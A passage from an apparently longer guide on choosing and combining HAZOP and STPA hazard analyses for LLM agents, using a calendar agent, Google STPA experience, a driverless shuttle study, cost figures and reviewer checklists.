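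Scoring teams against incidents gives them no credit for hazards they find and the developer fixes, because those incidents never happen. The developer can't ethically ignore the warnings while real users depend on the agent. Evaluators could instead run an unfixed copy with simulated users and data, or count how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous call. The scaffold can log blocked calls, which makes agents easier to study in this respect than chemical plants.

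The test would also need enough incidents. If one method foresees 70 per cent of incidents and the other 85 per cent, researchers would need roughly 50 to 120 distinct kinds of incident to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. The exact number depends on how much the two methods' lists of foreseen incidents overlap. A calendar agent is unlikely to produce that many kinds, so the test would have to cover several agents.

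A cheaper version would use past incidents. Teams would receive a description of an agent as it was just before something went wrong, and assessors would check whether the teams foresaw it. The incidents would have to be unpublished, because anyone who had read about PocketOS would immediately look for a token with too many permissions. Companies that run agents have such records, and researchers could learn more about the two methods from a few of these records than from another case study.

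## Choosing or combining the two methods for a given agent

Until someone runs such a test, developers have to choose a method based on their agent. Four features matter most, and they don't always favour the same method.

| Feature | Favours HAZOP | Favours STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | The developer wires it in advance | The model chooses it |
| Task | Narrow enough to state an intent for each flow | Open-ended, but with outcomes that everyone wants to avoid |
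| Main route to harm | Data reaches the wrong place | The agent acts wrongly, too late or not at all |
| People and other agents | One user, plus outsiders known only through their messages | Several people or agents with authority over the same thing |

HAZOP suits a hard-coded workflow because each step has its own input, output and purpose, which the team can read from the code. When the model plans freely, there are many more possible paths between steps. STPA works better here because the analyst describes the circumstances that make a call unsafe, whatever path led to it.

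This preference can reverse for large systems. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* shows a data-flow diagram with 33 boxes, which is simple by Google's standards, whereas a typical control structure there has 10 to 15. Google engineers writing for USENIX say that such data-flow models are almost always incomplete or out of date. For a workflow with a hundred steps, it may be better to start with STPA and use it to pick the few steps that deserve a HAZOP.

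HAZOP is of little use for analyzing the model's calls when the task is open-ended, as in the request to make Thursday easier, though it still works on tool results. STPA also requires the system's purpose to be clear. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Snover recalls that teams often fall silent when an analyst asks what their system is supposed to do. A developer who can't answer that question should work out the answer before starting either method.

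An analysis based on a control structure can miss harm from disclosed data. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, give the example of a cooling system. An STPA-Sec analyst asks when the command "increase the water flow" would be insecure, but not whether the channel that carries the command is secure. An analysis of the calendar agent could have a similar gap if the agent's scaffold copies every context to an outside company that stores logs. The medical appointment would then leave the system without any tool call, so the table of unsafe control actions would have no cell for it. A HAZOP team that follows the text to all its destinations would find the log.

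STPA is stronger when the danger comes from the agent's actions, particularly when both acting and not acting can cause harm. Its advantage is smaller if timing is the only concern, since the two teams in the Finnish port trial found mostly the same timing hazards.

The last feature depends on who controls the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. If Bob's agent belongs to the same company, an analyst can put both agents in one control structure and constrain them. If Bob works for a client, the developer has to negotiate any constraint on his agent. If Bob's agent is unknown, the developer controls only what the calendar agent accepts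 and sends, and guide words suit those messages well.

The calendar agent plans freely and shares events with other agents, which favours STPA, but its task is narrow and its worst harm is a disclosure, which favours HAZOP.

### An STPA that follows the data

Yu, Wagner and Luo rebuilt STPA-Sec around data and called the result STPA-DFSec. It keeps the four steps but changes what the analysts examine:

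1. They list losses and the weaknesses that could lead to them, with confidentiality, integrity and availability as prompts.
2. They draw the functions that process data, such as "encrypt" and "transmit", and the flows between them. This diagram replaces the control structure.
3. They ask how each function could create a weakness by not running, by running or by taking too long.
4. They look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, whatever calls it, its computing resources and its links.

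One study applied both STPA-Sec and STPA-DFSec to a system that unlocks a car from a phone. In one STPA-Sec scenario, an attacker alters the phone's software. This corresponds to three scenarios in STPA-DFSec: the software skips the encryption and reports success, a forged key replaces the real one, or the attacker changes the encryption algorithm. One faulty function can also affect several control actions, because registering, logging in and locking the door all use the same functions.

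The example is good evidence that following the data gives finer detail. It is weaker evidence that STPA-Sec overlooks confidentiality, because the STPA-Sec analysis also recorded that registration could leak the account name and password. Both analyses started from the same list of weaknesses, which included leaks.

Yu and colleagues present their method as a complement to STPA-Sec. They recommend their method when the main concern is how data is processed and sent, and for engineers who design the technical structure. They recommend STPA-Sec when the main concern is providing a secure service, and for people who decide what the system should do. Neither method ranks the scenarios it finds.

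An agent developer would have to extend the method beyond deliberate attacks, which are all the case study considers, because the calendar leak had no attacker. The developer also can't divide the model into smaller functions, so most of the extra detail would concern the scaffold, which fetches events, trims the context, stores notes and writes logs.

### A HAZOP in the middle of an STPA

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascaded Safety Analysis and Test Scenario Generation Techniques for Autonomous Driving*, kept the control structure and added a HAZOP. They analysed WATonoBus, a driverless shuttle that runs on a ring road at the University of Waterloo with a person on board for emergencies. They worked in this order:

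1. In STPA's first step, they set out the operating conditions and the hazards, such as a collision or a broken traffic rule.
2. In the second step, they drew the control structure.
3. They carried out a HAZOP on each functional block, with seven guide words that include "intermittent" and "locked", and asked how each malfunction would affect the blocks downstream.
4. They used the results in STPA's third step to give the unsafe control actions more precise contexts.
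5. They looked for causes in the fourth step, and then generated test cases for a simulator.

The HAZOP identified 35 malfunctions and five hazardous conditions that could lead to a crash, such as a slow reaction to the surroundings. Its main contribution was to make the contexts of unsafe control actions measurable. For the perception software, "less than intended" means a larger error in locating objects. An unsafe control action can then refer to an error above a certain distance, and testers can search for that distance. At a pedestrian crossing, the bus no longer met its safety requirement once the error reached about 0.47 metres.

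| Situation | Combinations of road users | Simulated tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Following a lane at a crossing | 12 | 133 (11%) |
| Passing through a T-junction | 3,072 | 82,443 (27%) |
| Pulling over at a bus stop | 512 | 18,895 (37%) |

The bus would not fail this often on the road, because the tests concentrated on difficult situations. Some failures at the bus stop happened because other vehicles had already filled it. The tests also showed the bus getting stuck in the middle of the junction, a problem the STPA had missed. Sun and colleagues did not test an STPA without the HAZOP, so it is unclear how much the HAZOP improved the results.

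Measurable contexts would help with agents too. "The model emails attendees when its calendar data is out of date" could become "when its calendar data is more than *m* minutes old", and developers could test which values of *m* are acceptable. However, the shuttle's testers skipped larger errors once it had failed at a smaller one, which assumes that worse data always leads to worse behaviour. A language model might act on an hour-old calendar but check a month-old one, so its developer should test the whole range.

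### One combined pass on the calendar agent

A lighter combination is to finish the STPA and then apply guide words only to the feedback behind its most serious unsafe control actions.

An outage at Google in 2021 shows why feedback deserves this attention. A program there cut the computing quota of any service that consistently used less than its allowance. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. It delayed the cut for several weeks so that people could intervene, but nobody received a warning. According to the engineers' account for USENIX, Google had paid close attention to how the program adjusted quotas but understood less well how it got its usage figures.

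In the calendar agent's UCA-10, discussed earlier, Bob's meeting is at 4 p.m., but the model's email gives the time as 3 p.m. The email depends on the result of `list_events`, and STPA's fourth step already includes questions about such feedback. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) tells analysts to consider whether the feedback is wrong, delayed, incomplete or missing. The table applies HAZOP's eleven guide words to the same result.

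| Guide word | Deviation in the `list_events` result | Compared with STPA's questions |
|---|---|---|
| No | The call fails, and the model relies on a time from an old note | Repeats "missing" |
| Less, part of | The list omits the meeting, or gives its time without a time zone | Repeats "incomplete" |
| Reverse, other than | The list shows the meeting as unmoved, or gives another meeting's time | Repeats "wrong" |
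| Late, before, after | The list is an old copy, dates from before Bob's agent moved the meeting, or arrives after the model has written the email | Repeats "delayed" |
| More | The list contains a year of weekly meetings with the same title | Adds a cause: the model reads the wrong entry |
| As well as | The meeting's description includes "Moved from 3 p.m." | Adds a cause: the model copies the old time |
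| Early | No clear meaning for the answer to a request | Dropped |

Eight of the eleven guide words repeat what STPA already covers. "As well as" adds the most useful cause. The agent might have written the note when it moved the meeting. The list would then be correct, current and complete, so the analyst would find nothing wrong with the feedback. The model could still copy the wrong time from the note.

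STPA's four questions suit an ordinary program, which reads the start time from one field and ignores everything else. A language model receives the whole text, so a true but unnecessary sentence can change what it does.

Without the guide word, the analyst would have recorded the mistake with no explanation. The note is a possible explanation, which a developer can test by running the agent with and without the note. If the note is the cause, the scaffold can fill in the time from the calendar's own field.

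In this example, an analyst who had already asked STPA's four questions could have applied only "more" and "as well as". Other feedback may need different guide words, such as "early" for a confirmation that arrives when the calendar service has accepted a change but not yet made it.

### What an analysis costs

Google has published several figures for the effort STPA required on its own systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* relays Google's 2021 account of a pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

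A later analysis, of a design for adding road closures to Google Maps, was much quicker. In the podcast, Klein says five engineers spent about 27 hours in total, including the time to fix what they found, although Klein and colleagues give 26. The engineers found seven design flaws, or one for roughly every four hours of work. They found three of them in the first 90 minutes, after examining about a fifth of the control structure. Nobody had built the system yet, so they only had to rewrite the design document to fix the flaws.

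One of those flaws could easily occur in an agent. The software compared each new list of closures with the previous list and sent only the differences to Google Maps. If an update failed, the closure never appeared, because the next comparison showed no difference. An agent that saves the note "Bob informed" before sending the email would make the same mistake.

Larger systems take longer to analyse. The USENIX article reports "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" for some of Google's most complex systems, with hundreds of scenarios found. STPA can also take little effort when applied to people's work. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) reports that three people spent about 50 hours over four months analysing a staff training programme on generative AI, and describes the result as accurate but not exhaustive.

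All these figures come from people who promote STPA inside Google, and none includes a HAZOP of the same system. The claim about prevented incidents also relies on hindsight. The Finnish trial does not support the claim in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA takes fewer resources, and how much HAZOP required varied widely between Guiochet's and Pumfrey's studies. Developers therefore have little basis for expecting either method to consistently take fewer resources.

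STPA also takes time to learn. Holthaus reports that Google's trainers struggled to teach people to draw a useful control structure in two days. About half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop attended, and most people who have taken the workshop did not go on to analyse their own systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. A small company without such a person may do better to hire an expert for its first analysis.

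Developers can also save money by stopping early. Klein says that Google usually completes about a fifth of an STPA, because that part already reveals so many problems. Snover acknowledges that this departs from the method taught at MIT, which expects analysts to resolve every scenario. For an agent, it makes sense to start with calls that nobody can undo, such as those that send email or delete data. Analysts should then record which calls they have not examined.

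### When to repeat the analysis

An analysis describes an agent at one moment, and developers change agents often, so the four changes in this table should trigger a review. The UCA and row numbers refer to the calendar agent's STPA and HAZOP tables.

| Change | What to review in the STPA | What to review in the HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model replaced | Every loss scenario that places the fault in the model, and its tests. The unsafe control actions stay. | Causes and consequences that assume how the model behaves, as in rows 1, 2 and 5. The deviations stay. |
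| Tool added, such as one that reads replies | Four new cells, and existing entries that the new data could affect. A reply may contain private details, which matters for UCA-9. | New nodes for the call and its result, and every later node that the result can reach, such as the email body in row 1. |
| Instructions changed, such as "explain why a meeting moved" | Loss scenarios, because the model may now cause UCA-9 by obeying. | The design intent of each affected node, and all its rows. Row 1 may no longer count as a deviation. |
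| Permissions widened, such as access to colleagues' calendars | Hazards, the "provided" cells for the tool, and the developer's decision to grant it. H-3 covers only the user's agreement, so colleagues may need a hazard of their own. | Consequences and safeguards for the node. In row 4, the wrong meeting could now be a colleague's. |

New instructions affect a HAZOP more than an STPA. HAZOP deviations are defined relative to the design intent, which new instructions can change, while an STPA unsafe control action describes an outcome that is unacceptable under any instructions.

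*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that a control structure makes it easier than a written description to see which actions a change affects. The hazard labels on unsafe control actions also let an analyst trace a change from an action to its hazards, or from a hazard to the related actions. An ordinary HAZOP table doesn't link its nodes, but a team can add links by recording downstream effects, as the WATonoBus analysts did.

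Some changes happen without the developer's involvement. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, or a calendar service may start returning an extra field. The scaffold can detect some of these changes by comparing the current model version, tool descriptions, instructions and permissions with those recorded in the analysis, and alerting someone when they differ. Only regular tests can reveal an update that the provider doesn't announce. The developer should also review the analysis after any incident that it did not cover.

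### Checks for a reviewer

Someone who has to approve an agent may receive a long table and have little time to read it. A reviewer can't establish that the table includes every hazard, but these checks should expose most inadequate work:

1. Compare the analysis with the agent that will go into use. The model version, instructions, tools and permissions should all match.
2. Take ten logged runs and find each tool call and each source of text in the diagram. Anything missing from the diagram is also missing from the tables. Check where the logs themselves go.
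3. Look for losses to people other than the user. An analysis of the calendar agent that never considers Bob's interests is incomplete.
4. Read five unsafe control actions and ask whether someone watching the system could tell when each context was true. For a HAZOP, read five design intents and try to describe a breach of each. If this is impossible, the entries are too vague to use.
5. Ask for the reason behind every empty cell and every dropped guide word. "Not applicable" is not a reason.
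6. For each decision that could cause serious harm, list the facts that a safe choice depends on and check that the model receives them. Missing or inadequate feedback is a frequent finding when Google introduces STPA to new teams.
7. Trace the three worst hazards to their safeguards. Each safeguard should have an owner and a test result. An instruction telling the model to behave does not count as a safeguard on its own.
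8. Find every statement about what the model believes. The analysts should label it as a hypothesis and either test it or show that the safeguard works even if it is false.
9. Check that a partial analysis lists what it left out, and that the developer has disabled or restricted any tool that nobody examined.
10. Ask a colleague who has not seen the analysis to spend an hour listing hazards from the system description alone. If the colleague finds a serious hazard that the analysis lacks, return the analysis to its authors and ask them to find out which step missed it.
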